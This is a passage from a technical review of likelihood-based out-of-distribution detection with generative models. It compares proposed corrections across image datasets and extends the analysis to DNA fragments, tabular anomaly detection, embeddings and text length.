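Zhang and colleagues use a counting example to explain how models with such large errors can still generate convincing images and score well on held-out data. Suppose the training distribution consists of a million equally likely images and the OOD distribution consists of 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of its probability from the in-distribution images to the OOD images, each in-distribution image has probability $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ and each OOD image has probability $10^{-6}$. Every OOD image is then more likely than every in-distribution image, yet the average log-likelihood of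 in-distribution images has fallen by only 0.01 nats. With 100 OOD images instead of 10,000, the model needs to move only 0.01% of its probability, and the average falls by 0.0001 nats.

The estimate of $2^{-1020}$ for SVHN strengthens the argument, because removing that much probability from house numbers would improve the fit to CIFAR-10 too little to detect with any training set. Zhang and colleagues add that the maximum likelihood loss rises sharply when a model gives too little probability to real data, but hardly at all when it leaves some elsewhere.

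They argue that overlap would have odd consequences. If SVHN and CIFAR-10 shared images, no detector could separate them perfectly, and a worse model could be a better detector. They demonstrated the second point by treating a pretrained Glow as the true source of data and training another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The copy was a worse model, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. The experiment confirms that a worse model can be a better detector, but it doesn't show that this is absurd, so someone who believes in overlap could accept it.

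Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector works against every out-of-distribution source. A detector reduces each input to a single score, and many inputs share the same score. Moving probability among inputs with equal scores can turn the training distribution into a different one with exactly the same spread of scores, so the detector can only guess which of the two an input came from. For example, suppose the training distribution is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the score is its log-density. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate wherever the two coordinates have different signs moves all the points into two of the four quadrants. Their distances from the centre stay the same, and so do their scores.

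The theorem holds even for a detector that knows the training distribution perfectly. It matters less in practice because the undetectable distribution is tailored to one score, and another score might detect it easily. But it means that a claim to detect OOD data in general, without specifying which kinds, cannot be true.

### The noise experiments of 2026

The entropy explanation suggests an experiment: raise the entropy of the OOD images and see whether the order recovers. The faint noise that Kim and Yoon added to SVHN did this. At a standard deviation of about 0.01 it restored the order, for a Glow trained on CelebA as well as for one trained on CIFAR-10. They derive a guarantee from the identity. If $q'$ is the noised version of $q$ in $d$ dimensions, then

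$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{q'}[\log p] \ge \tfrac{d}{2}\log\!\big(e^{2H(q)/d} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\big) - H(p^*) - D(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

The first term is a lower limit on the entropy of the noised images, which grows with $\sigma$. The bound leaves out $D(q'\,\|\,p)$, which cannot be negative.

An image plus independent noise has at least the entropy of the noise, and no model can encode data in fewer bits on average than their entropy. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0104 has an entropy of about 3.46 bits per value, as much as Glow needed for a CIFAR-10 test image in the 2018 figures. Above that noise level, any model with Glow's score on CIFAR-10 must rank the noised house numbers lower on average, whatever it has learned about content. This bound predicts the turning point well, which confirms that entropy can control the order. But since enough noise was certain to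 produce this outcome, it is weaker evidence about why clean house numbers scored highly.

In practice, there is no way to know in advance which images need noise, so Kim and Yoon's method adds less noise to images that more closely resemble the training set. It measures resemblance by $\lambda$, the highest cosine similarity between the features of the test image and those of any training image. The features come from ResNet-152, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The noise has standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$, or $0.1(1-\lambda)$ in the noise-only variant. The method with scaled noise scored at least 0.92 on all ten dataset pairs. The table shows the results for five of these pairs with a residual flow.

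| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Scaled noise | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Similarity alone did at least as well as the noise-only score on all ten pairs, and the two never differed by more than 0.007. This is expected if the flow only measures the strength of the noise. Less similar images get stronger noise, and the flow assigns stronger noise a lower likelihood, so its scores reproduce the encoder's ranking with small random errors. The noise-only input doesn't contain the original image, so the image's entropy cannot have affected the score.

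Kim and Yoon ran a control to show that the flow contributes something, though they do not claim to beat similarity alone. They replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the two sources only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Adding noise according to these numbers and scoring with a flow trained on SVHN gave 0.816 on CIFAR-10, so the flow added information. However, the same flow scored 0.997 on that pair without noise. All three pairs in the control used SVHN as the training data, where no reversal occurs. A control with weak similarities on a reversed pair would be much more informative.

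A test on corrupted MNIST digits slightly supports the entropy explanation. Scaled noise scored higher than similarity alone on brightness changes (0.992 against 0.983) and lower on resized digits (0.768 against 0.788), as expected if the flow helps only when a corruption changes entropy. Most of the other differences were below 0.005.

When Kim and Yoon used pure Gaussian noise of varying strength as the OOD data, a flow trained on CelebA began to reject it at about the same low noise level as one trained on SVHN, well before one trained on CIFAR-10. They consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's, so entropy alone cannot explain the difference. They attribute it to the divergence term, which their method does not control.

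### Where the explanations make different predictions

Entropy and intrinsic dimension both predict that simpler data will score higher than more complex data. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) still finds this with Glow, where the effect on SVHN is strongest when the training data are the more complex. The two explanations give different predictions when data become narrower without losing any directions of variation. The Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9 fills all 3,072 dimensions, so a test based on dimension would not flag it, while the entropy identity correctly predicts its higher score. Moving photographs towards mid-grey similarly shrinks every variation but removes none, apart from rounding. Its effect on Glow in 2018 therefore fits the entropy explanation better than the dimension one.

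Typicality predicts that OOD inputs will have unusual likelihoods, whether high or low. The CelebA and NotMNIST failures are evidence against this as a general rule, but they do not contradict the entropy identity, which allows the averages to be equal.

If coordinates are the cause, an invertible change to how images store brightness should be able to change the likelihood ranking, even after retraining on the new format, while an ideal likelihood ratio should stay the same. Explanations based on entropy differences or estimation error don't predict any particular effect of the new format on SVHN. Training the same flow on images stored with different brightness curves would test this with little compute.

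If estimation error causes the reversal, a model should be able to lose it without fitting its training data any worse. There is some evidence that models can. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to assign lower probability to chosen OOD images and found that its likelihoods for familiar images could stay high. Kirichenko and colleagues had already shown that a flow can learn such a separation. Kamkari and colleagues object that poor fit cannot be the cause, because flows also give their own generated samples lower likelihood than OOD images. But the model in the counting example does this too, because nearly all of its samples come from the million familiar images, each of which is less probable than an unfamiliar one.

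The entropy and estimation-error explanations are more compatible than the dispute between their proponents suggests. If the two sources do not overlap, a perfect model has an infinite divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$, which no entropy difference can outweigh. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that the finite scores seen in practice are therefore evidence of some misfit. On the rough figures for SVHN, a model needs about 4,300 bits of divergence to offset the entropy difference, and ordinary training produces about 1,000.

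## Whether the corrections work on other models and test images

The papers that proposed these corrections tested them mostly on pairs of datasets where plain likelihood fails. Other groups have since compared competing corrections, and their results vary widely with the model, the test images and possibly the method each group used to shrink the images.

### CIFAR-10 against SVHN

The table lists AUROCs for two corrections, using models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The corrections are taking the likelihood ratio with a background model trained on noised images, and subtracting the compressed file size. The files were compressed as PNGs, except by Osada and colleagues, who used JPEG2000.

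| Experiment | Model | Noise-trained ratio | File-size subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.930 | – |
| Serrà and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | – | 0.787 |
| Serrà and colleagues | Glow | – | 0.787 |
| Cai and Li | PixelCNN++ | 0.949 | 0.737 |
| Cai and Li | Glow | 0.161 | 0.883 |
| Cai and Li | VAE | 0.050 | 0.907 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | – | 0.823 |
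| Schirrmeister and colleagues | Glow | – | 0.754 |
| Osada and colleagues | Glow | 0.542 | 0.941 |
| Kim and Yoon | Residual flow | 0.851 | 0.794 |

Subtracting file size works on this pair for every model and every group. The noise-trained ratio works on PixelCNN++, for which Ren and colleagues designed it, and on the residual flow, but fails on Glow and the VAE.

The ratio also helps with different images in different models. Against MNIST digits, Cai and Li measured 0.092 with PixelCNN++ and 0.902 with the VAE, whereas on SVHN the value was higher with PixelCNN++. If the ratio worked by cancelling empty background, it should help with the same images in every model.

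On Glow, subtracting the background model hardly changes how the simpler images rank, with the AUROC on MNIST moving from 0.001 to 0.003. This may be because PixelCNN++ can combine a narrow peak at the predicted value with a thin spread over all the others, which suits images with occasional random pixels, while Glow's coupling layers set a single scale for each value. A Glow trained on noised images may therefore have to spread its density widely everywhere. It would then no longer favour smooth images strongly enough to cancel the bias. This would not explain the VAE's result, because its decoder is as flexible as PixelCNN++.

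### Averages over many test sets

Cai and Li ran the broadest of these comparisons across model types. The next table gives their average AUROCs over nine OOD datasets for the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST models, and over four for the CelebA model. Likelihood regret, explained below, applies only to VAEs.

| Score | Glow, CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | VAE, CIFAR-10 | VAE, Fashion-MNIST | VAE, CelebA |
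|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.264 | 0.857 | 0.952 |
| Noise-trained ratio | 0.155 | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| File-size subtraction | 0.727 | 0.877 | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.952 |
| Extra high-frequency channel | 0.802 | 0.926 | 0.906 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Likelihood regret, encoder | – | – | 0.926 | 0.994 | 0.877 |
| Likelihood regret, code | – | – | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.588 |

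The CIFAR-10 averages are less informative than they look because they favour any score that penalises simple images. Seven of the nine OOD datasets are simpler than CIFAR-10, and only LSUN and random noise are busier. Simply reversing the likelihood rule is useless as a correction, yet it would average 0.779 on Glow, 0.774 on PixelCNN++ and 0.736 on the VAE. Those averages are higher than the noise-trained ratio's on all three models and higher than the file-size subtraction's on Glow.

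With the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, plain likelihood failed severely only on MNIST, where its AUROC was 0.165. Subtracting file size raised that to 0.932 but lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.508 on LSUN and from 1.000 to 0.490 on noise, and the average AUROC fell.

For CelebA, the images were 128×128 pixels, and the OOD sets were plants and animals, two collections of scenes, and close-up textures. Cai and Li present this experiment as the first demonstration that generative models can detect OOD images in datasets beyond the CIFAR scale. But plain likelihood already averaged 0.952, so there was no reversal to correct. The experiment is a fair test of whether a correction does harm, and the noise-trained ratio and both forms of likelihood regret made detection worse. The OOD sets did not include house numbers, on which a residual flow trained on smaller CelebA images scored 0.016.

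### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit introduced likelihood regret for VAEs in 2020. It measures how much better an image would score if the VAE's encoder were adjusted for that image alone. Write $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi)$ for the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood, with decoder weights $\theta$ and encoder weights $\phi$. The score is

$$\mathrm{regret}(x) = \max_{\phi'}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi') - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi),$$

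and a high value marks an image as OOD. For a familiar image the encoder should already be close to its best, so retraining it gains little.

Suppose retraining raises a familiar photograph's score from −10,000 to −9,950 nats and a smooth house number's from −8,000 to −7,600. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its regret is 400 nats, compared with 50 for the photograph. Whatever makes smooth images score highly raises both of the house number's scores, so much of the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Regret is a kind of likelihood ratio in which the image's own best result replaces the background model. A variant that keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts only the code might seem to need less computation, but it did much worse in all three of Cai and Li's tests.

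The encoder version of regret had the highest average of any score for the VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, yet its AUROC on LSUN with the CIFAR-10 model was only 0.403. Cai and Li suggest that regret depends on the VAE overfitting a small dataset, which leaves a lot of room for improvement on other images, and that this explains its weaker results on CelebA. The cause of the low LSUN result is less clear. The decoder stays fixed, so retraining the encoder might help little with an image that the decoder cannot produce from any code. But the decoder presumably cannot produce random noise either, and regret detected noise with an AUROC of 0.999.

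Likelihood regret is slow because it needs a separate optimisation for every test image. Chauhan and colleagues retrained the encoder for 100 rounds per image and found their brightness correction 50 to 100 times faster. In Cai and Li's CelebA test, regret took 3.6 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for plain likelihood.

### The disagreement over LSUN

Research groups' results conflict most on LSUN, a dataset of images of rooms and buildings. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Cai and Li found that subtracting the PNG size ruins detection, and that adding the high-frequency channel lowers the score further, to 0.114. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the same subtraction improves detection.

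| Model | Experiment | SVHN, likelihood | LSUN, likelihood | LSUN, likelihood minus PNG size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Cai and Li | 0.070 | 0.890 | 0.213 |
| Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| PixelCNN++ | Cai and Li | 0.129 | 0.852 | 0.640 |
| PixelCNN++ | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.126 | 0.748 | 0.876 |

The two groups' plain likelihoods, which don't involve a compressor, agree closely on SVHN but differ on LSUN. LSUN images need resizing and SVHN images don't, which suggests that the groups scored different versions of LSUN.

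Resizing can change an image's smoothness drastically. If a texture's pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, shrinking it eightfold in each direction by averaging each 8×8 block reduces the standard deviation to 5, while keeping one pixel from each block leaves it at 40. The second version would get a much lower likelihood, which raises the plain AUROC, and a much larger file, which makes the subtraction overcorrect. Cai and Li's results look like the second case, and Schirrmeister and colleagues' more like the first.

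Mismatched units are another possible explanation. Serrà and colleagues measured both terms of their score in bits per pixel value, but Cai and Li do not give units for their formula. If an implementation combined a log-likelihood in nats with a file size in bits, the file size would get 1.44 times its proper weight. On Glow, that would lower the AUROC on LSUN and raise it on SVHN, in line with Cai and Li's figures. But Cai and Li's PixelCNN++ result on SVHN is lower than Schirrmeister and colleagues', and no error in the subtraction could affect the plain likelihoods.

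The choice of scenes also matters. Osada and colleagues tested three LSUN categories separately with Glow and JPEG2000, and the subtraction scored 0.543 on bedrooms, 0.361 on living rooms and 0.614 on towers. None of the three groups reports varying the resizing method while keeping the model fixed, so the cause is still unclear. An easy way to test the resizing explanation would be to prepare one set of LSUN images both ways and score them with a single trained Glow.

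Whatever the cause, the reported error bars understate the uncertainty. Cai and Li's repeated runs differ by a few thousandths, while the two groups' results for Glow and PNG on LSUN differ by 0.62.

### Ratios between matched and mismatched models

Schirrmeister and colleagues' ratio, which uses a background model trained on general photographs, is more dependable than the noise-trained version. They compared combinations of Glow and PixelCNN++ on nine dataset pairs.

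| In-distribution model | Likelihood | Minus PNG size | Minus general Glow | Minus general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 | 0.532 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.632 | 0.763 | 0.862 | 0.870 |

Each model does best on average with a background model of its own kind. PixelCNN++ does almost as well with a Glow background model, but Glow scores below plain likelihood when paired with a PixelCNN++ background model, which fits the CIFAR photographs much better than Glow does.

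The same approach gave modest results on brain scans. When one type of magnetic resonance image was in-distribution and three other types were OOD, plain likelihood scored 0.533. Subtracting the likelihood under the model of general photographs raised the score to 0.683, and using a background model trained on all four types of scan raised it to 0.783. The choice of training images for the background model therefore matters, and someone with unusual images may need to assemble their own collection.

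When Osada and colleagues tried this ratio with Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it was the only rival to their own method that scored above 0.60 on every test set. It scored between 0.62 and 0.94 on the photographs in the CIFAR-10 tests, where the noise-trained ratio scored between 0.29 and 0.66. However, one of the test sets was TinyImageNet, which had also supplied the general model's training images, so the ratio's 0.814 there is not a fair estimate for a collection that the general model has never seen.

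### Swapping the training and test data

Kim and Yoon (2026) reran several older scores on residual flows, testing five pairs of datasets in both directions. The typicality column shows results for the likelihood-based typicality test on single images, and the two-variable column shows results for Osada and colleagues' detector.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | File-size subtraction | Typicality | Noise-trained ratio | Two variables |
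|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.892 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.795 | 0.855 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 0.933 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.405 |
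| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 0.685 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.849 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 0.992 |
| Average | | 0.613 | 0.773 | 0.841 | 0.694 | 0.859 |

Every correction has a higher average score than plain likelihood, but each falls below 0.41 on at least one pair. The noise-trained ratio does well on the two pairs that Ren and colleagues used, garments against digits and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But with digits as the training data, it lowers the score from a nearly perfect 0.979 to 0.087.

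Chauhan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared methods with VAEs on nine datasets. The noise-trained ratio did very well with SVHN as the training data and CelebA as the OOD set, but failed when the two were swapped. File-size subtraction did well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but poorly on the reverse, and it often failed on random noise. For a VAE trained on CelebA, likelihood regret and file-size subtraction both detected SVHN better than Chauhan and colleagues' brightness correction, but the brightness correction had the best average. Nearly every method did poorly with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The comparison was not entirely even, since their VAEs used 20 latent dimensions and the rivals' used 100, and they describe contrast stretching only for their own score.

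It is still unclear how much the corrections worsen detection when the training and test datasets are swapped. For models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, file-size subtraction scored 0.991 in Kim and Yoon's test, 0.744 in Schirrmeister and colleagues' test with Glow and PNG, and 0.081 in Osada and colleagues' test with Glow and JPEG2000.

The discrepancy is even odder for the two-variable detector. With a residual flow trained on CIFAR-10, Osada and colleagues reported 0.935 on SVHN and 0.999 on CelebA, while Kim and Yoon's version gave 0.892 and 0.405. Again, the results are close on SVHN and far apart on images that each group had to shrink. But the groups also used different compressors and separately trained flows, so this only weakly supports the resizing explanation.

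Some published figures are doubtful. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, Osada and colleagues list identical AUROCs for MNIST and NotMNIST in each of the five rows of their table. The MNIST AUROCs also do not fit their precision-recall results, since one method has an AUROC of 0.976 but an area of only 0.517 under the precision-recall curve. The MNIST AUROCs are probably a copying error, and the 0.986 reported for their Glow detector on MNIST may belong to NotMNIST.

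### Tuning and the choice of pairs

Independent groups mostly ran the noise-trained ratio with a fixed noise rate. Osada and colleagues used 0.15, Kim and Yoon used 0.2, and Chauhan and colleagues used 0.1 for colour images and 0.3 for grey ones. Ren and colleagues had chosen their rate using other OOD images, so some of the failures in these comparisons may come from poor settings. But a user who has no OOD images cannot tune the ratio this way, so the untuned results may better reflect how it performs in practice.

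Tuning a method on validation images also builds in an assumption about whether unfamiliar images will be simpler or busier than the training data. Kim and Yoon make a similar point about their own method, suggesting that anyone who can guess whether OOD data will have higher or lower entropy should set the noise strength accordingly. They used one strength for all ten pairs, from a range where results had levelled off, but they found that range on the evaluation pairs. They recommend using a separate OOD dataset instead. Cai and Li likewise found their best weight for the high-frequency channel, 1.5, from results averaged over their test sets.

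No detector can work against every possible source of OOD data, so each must assume something about that data. A fair test would tune on one group of datasets and report results on others, including some that are simpler than the training data and some that are more complex. Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that the papers on the noise-trained ratio and file-size subtraction include no tests on cases where plain likelihood works well. In their own tests of such cases, subtracting the PNG size lowered Glow's AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.983 to 0.744.

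### Checking a score for leftover dependence

A high AUROC cannot show whether a correction has removed a confound or merely reversed it. More direct checks are possible.

The easiest check is to correlate the corrected score with file size, contrast or the share of background, separately within each dataset because pooling can inflate the correlation. A weak correlation does not rule out a strong dependence, however. If images with brightness 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have scores of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, the correlation is zero even though brightness completely determines the score. The U-shaped brightness bias in VAEs has roughly this form, so plotting the score against brightness is safer than relying on a single coefficient.

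A stronger check is to change the statistic without changing the content, then recompute the *corrected* score. Choi and colleagues did this for the noise-trained ratio by brightening images of faces, and the ratio failed badly. The mixed Fourier images would be a good test for the other corrections, but Schirrmeister and colleagues report results on them only for Glow's plain likelihood. Osada and colleagues edited CIFAR-10 images but report no results on them for their finished detector.

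Whether a detector should respond to such edits depends on the task. Chauhan and colleagues added four kinds of noise to familiar images and counted the noisy copies as outliers. Their correction usually improved detection, especially when the noise was stronger. This is useful for finding faulty cameras but causes false alarms when the goal is to find unfamiliar objects.

The remaining check is to match the test sets on the statistic. Imagine a detector that flags every image with a small file and ignores everything else. Of 100 familiar images, 80 have large files and 20 have small ones, and for 100 unfamiliar images the numbers are reversed. The AUROC is

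$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80,$$

with ties counted as half. Now keep only 20 small and 20 large files from each group. The AUROC drops to 0.5, which exposes the detector. A detector that recognised the objects would keep most of its score.

None of these comparisons matched its test images in this way. Contrast stretching comes closest, because it made the distributions of pixel variance in Chauhan and colleagues' colour datasets overlap more. It still leaves differences in texture and file size.

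CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are naturally a rough match, since both contain small photographs of similar style but different classes. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.517 on CIFAR-100 with plain likelihood, 0.573 after subtracting the PNG size and 0.668 with the general-photograph ratio. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 0.492, 0.441 and 0.528. The related classes make this pair hard to separate, but a classifier trained with CIFAR-10's labels and extra outlier images reached 0.933 on CIFAR-100. So when the image statistics are similar, the corrections that raise scores so much on house numbers capture only a small part of the difference in content.

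## Whether the findings carry over to data other than images

All the evidence discussed so far comes from images, and most of the suspected confounds, such as black backgrounds and contrast, exist only in images. But any data can have simple statistics that affect the likelihood, so the same failure could appear in another form. In tests on DNA, tabular data, text and brain recordings, plain likelihood fails badly in some cases and works well in others, and the statistic responsible differs by data type.

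### DNA and the share of G and C

Ren and colleagues designed their DNA test for classifiers that are trained on known bacteria but will often receive sequences from unknown ones. By the estimates they cite, 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified. Ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 were in-distribution, 60 classes discovered from 2011 to 2016 served as OOD data for tuning, and another 60 discovered later were the OOD test set. They cut each genome into fragments of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines. Their generative model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts each letter from the ones before it.

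The share of DNA letters that are G or C ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. To see how this share can affect the likelihood, suppose a simplified model ignores the order of the letters and gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each. Each G or C then adds 1.74 bits to the negative log-likelihood, and each A or T adds 2.32. For a 250-letter fragment, the total is about 478 bits if 70% of the letters are G or C, and about 522 if 40% are. The first fragment's log-likelihood is therefore 44 bits higher, whatever genes it contains.

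| Score | AUROC | Known fragments wrongly flagged when catching 80% of unknown ones |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.626 | 66% |
| Likelihood ratio, noise only | 0.732 | 53% |
| Likelihood ratio, noise and weight penalty | 0.755 | 47% |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.695 | 57% |

The plain likelihood is a poor detector here because the share of G and C adds noise to its ranking without reversing it. The likelihood ratio is roughly independent of that share, as Ren and colleagues intended, but it still scores only 0.755, far below its near-perfect score on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST.

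Much of the remaining difficulty probably comes from real similarity between known and unknown bacteria, which belong to the same family tree. The ratio detects a new class more easily the more genetically distant it is from the known ones (a correlation of 0.570). The correction may also discard useful evidence. Related bacteria tend to have similar shares of G and C, so an unusual share is weak evidence that a fragment comes from an unfamiliar group. The black background of an image carries much less information about whether the image shows a shirt.

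### Likelihood on 47 tables

In a table, each example is a row of features, such as a patient's measurements or the details of a payment. Kirichenko and colleagues had tried flows on two tables and found that OOD rows got lower likelihoods on average than in-distribution rows, though the two groups overlapped a lot. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon ran a much larger test on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard anomaly detection collection. They trained a simple constant-volume flow on half of the normal rows in each dataset, scored the other half together with the anomalies, and compared the flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors.

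The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.8575, compared with 0.8363 for the next best detector. It came first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6%. It also beat the typicality test on every overall measure. Kim, Phee and Yoon chose one setting per detector by its average AUROC over these same datasets, so all the averages are probably a little high, but the flow got no special advantage from this.

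### What counts as a reversal

A low AUROC can mean that a likelihood is misleading or just that the anomalies are hard to find. To separate the two, Kim, Phee and Yoon define a "counterintuitive" failure by comparison with other detectors. Let $A_0$ be the AUROC of the likelihood and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ those of the $k$ rivals. A failure has to meet two conditions:

$$\frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } A_i > A_0}{k} > \beta, \qquad \min_{i:\,A_i > A_0}(A_i - A_0) > \gamma.$$

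A dataset qualifies only if enough rivals (set by $\beta$) do better than the likelihood and even the closest of those beats it by a clear margin (set by $\gamma$). None of the 47 datasets qualifies with $\beta$ between 8/13 and 12/13 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 0.6, and lowering $\gamma$ to 0.002 does not change this result.

This definition can hide a real reversal. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was 0.4652, so anomalies tended to get higher likelihoods than normal rows. This does not count as a failure under the definition, because only seven of the 13 rivals did better, the closest by just 0.0002. Eight of the rivals also scored below 0.5, which Kim, Phee and Yoon take as a sign that the dataset is hard for all the detectors. But difficulty alone should give scores around 0.5. If most detectors really do rank anomalies as more normal than normal rows, they may well share a confound,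 which comparing the flow with those detectors cannot reveal.

The second condition is also fragile. Suppose a likelihood scored 0.05, twelve rivals scored 0.95 and one scored 0.051. This would clearly be a reversal, but it would not count as one under the definition because the smallest gap is 0.001.

Neither problem weakens the main finding much. No rival beat the flow by more than 0.1663 on any table, a margin reached on yeast, so nothing like the invented case occurred. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, and below 0.6 on five. Those counts need no special definition and are better evidence than the zero failures. Even the yeast result is close enough to 0.5 that it has little effect on the finding.

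### Fewer dimensions and weaker correlations

Kim, Phee and Yoon give two reasons why detection works better on tables than on images. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. They extend the entropy identity to show that, when the normal data are sufficiently more varied than the anomalies, the bound on the likelihood gap worsens in proportion to the number of dimensions.

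In the earlier example of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.9, the AUROC is practically zero with 3,072 dimensions, about 0.15 with 100, and 0.37 with 10. Each feature is equally misleading in all three cases, but as features are added, their small biases add up faster than their random variation does.

To test the idea, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained a flow with fully connected layers on those components. The table gives the flow's AUROCs.

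| Trained on | OOD images | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

With fewer components, bad results improve and good results get worse, as the argument predicts. But none of the reversed pairs rises above 0.5, even at 30 components, a typical size for a table. Low dimension therefore weakens a reversal without removing it, and cannot fully explain why the flow averages 0.86 on tables. The anomalies in tables must mostly differ from normal rows in a way the density rule can detect, perhaps because faults and frauds tend to be more scattered than normal cases. This explanation remains a guess, because Kim, Phee and Yoon say they do not know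 how the entropies of normal and anomalous rows compare in real tables.

The evidence from InternetAds, a real table with 1,555 features, the most in ADBench, is mixed. The flow's AUROC was 0.875 with all the original features and fell to 0.818 after a reduction to 500 components. Keeping 90% of those components raised it, but only to 0.858.

The second proposed reason is that the features of a table are less correlated than the pixels of an image. As a rough measure, Kim, Phee and Yoon divide a dataset's intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, by its number of features. Strong correlations make this ratio small. It is 0.4% for CIFAR-10 and 1.9% for MNIST, compared with 42% for a table of satellite measurements and 70% for one of gamma-ray events. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows trained on images mostly learn to predict pixels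 from their neighbours, because the features of a table are much less useful for predicting one another.

The evidence linking correlation to performance among tabular datasets is weaker. Of the 28 datasets where the flow did not come first or second, 75% had a ratio below 0.4, but this figure means little without the corresponding share for the other 19. The network design also differs, since flows for tables have no convolutions, and Schirrmeister and colleagues had already found that removing convolutions could eliminate the reversal on digits.

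Kim, Phee and Yoon exclude raw genomic tables, which can list the activity of tens of thousands of genes, many of which rise and fall together. They argue that nobody analyses such data without first condensing it. That may be so, but their explanation predicts trouble for data with very many, highly correlated features, so raw tables would have been the most informative test.

### Images and text turned into embeddings

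ADBench also includes ten image and text datasets stored as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes to summarise each input. The flow beat the other deep detectors on nine of them. Its AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 embeddings and 0.946 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 0.584 on SVHN and 0.501 on IMDB film reviews, where the best competing detector reached 0.540.

Each dataset supplies both its normal and its anomalous examples, so these results do not show that embeddings fix the best-known reversal, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Kim, Phee and Yoon find that embeddings have less redundancy than pixels. CIFAR-10 has an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23 out of 512 as embeddings and 11 out of 3,072 as pixels. This is consistent with their account, but an embedding also changes what the numbers represent, and that could matter more than how strongly they are correlated.

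### Text and the effect of length

All the images in a test have the same number of values, but texts vary in length, and each extra token (a word or part of a word) lowers the total log-likelihood. Many detectors therefore use the average log-likelihood per token, or perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative of that average.

Averaging log-likelihood over tokens does not remove the effect of length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studies the detection of machine-written text, where a detector flags texts whose average log-likelihood is too high rather than too low, because language models tend to generate text to which they assign high probability. A threshold set on human texts of 200 tokens, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, flagged only 1.0% of human texts of 10 tokens. Very short texts must therefore have lower averages, probably because the first few tokens have little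 context. Short texts have higher total log-likelihoods but lower averages, so the direction of this confound depends on how the score is adjusted for length.

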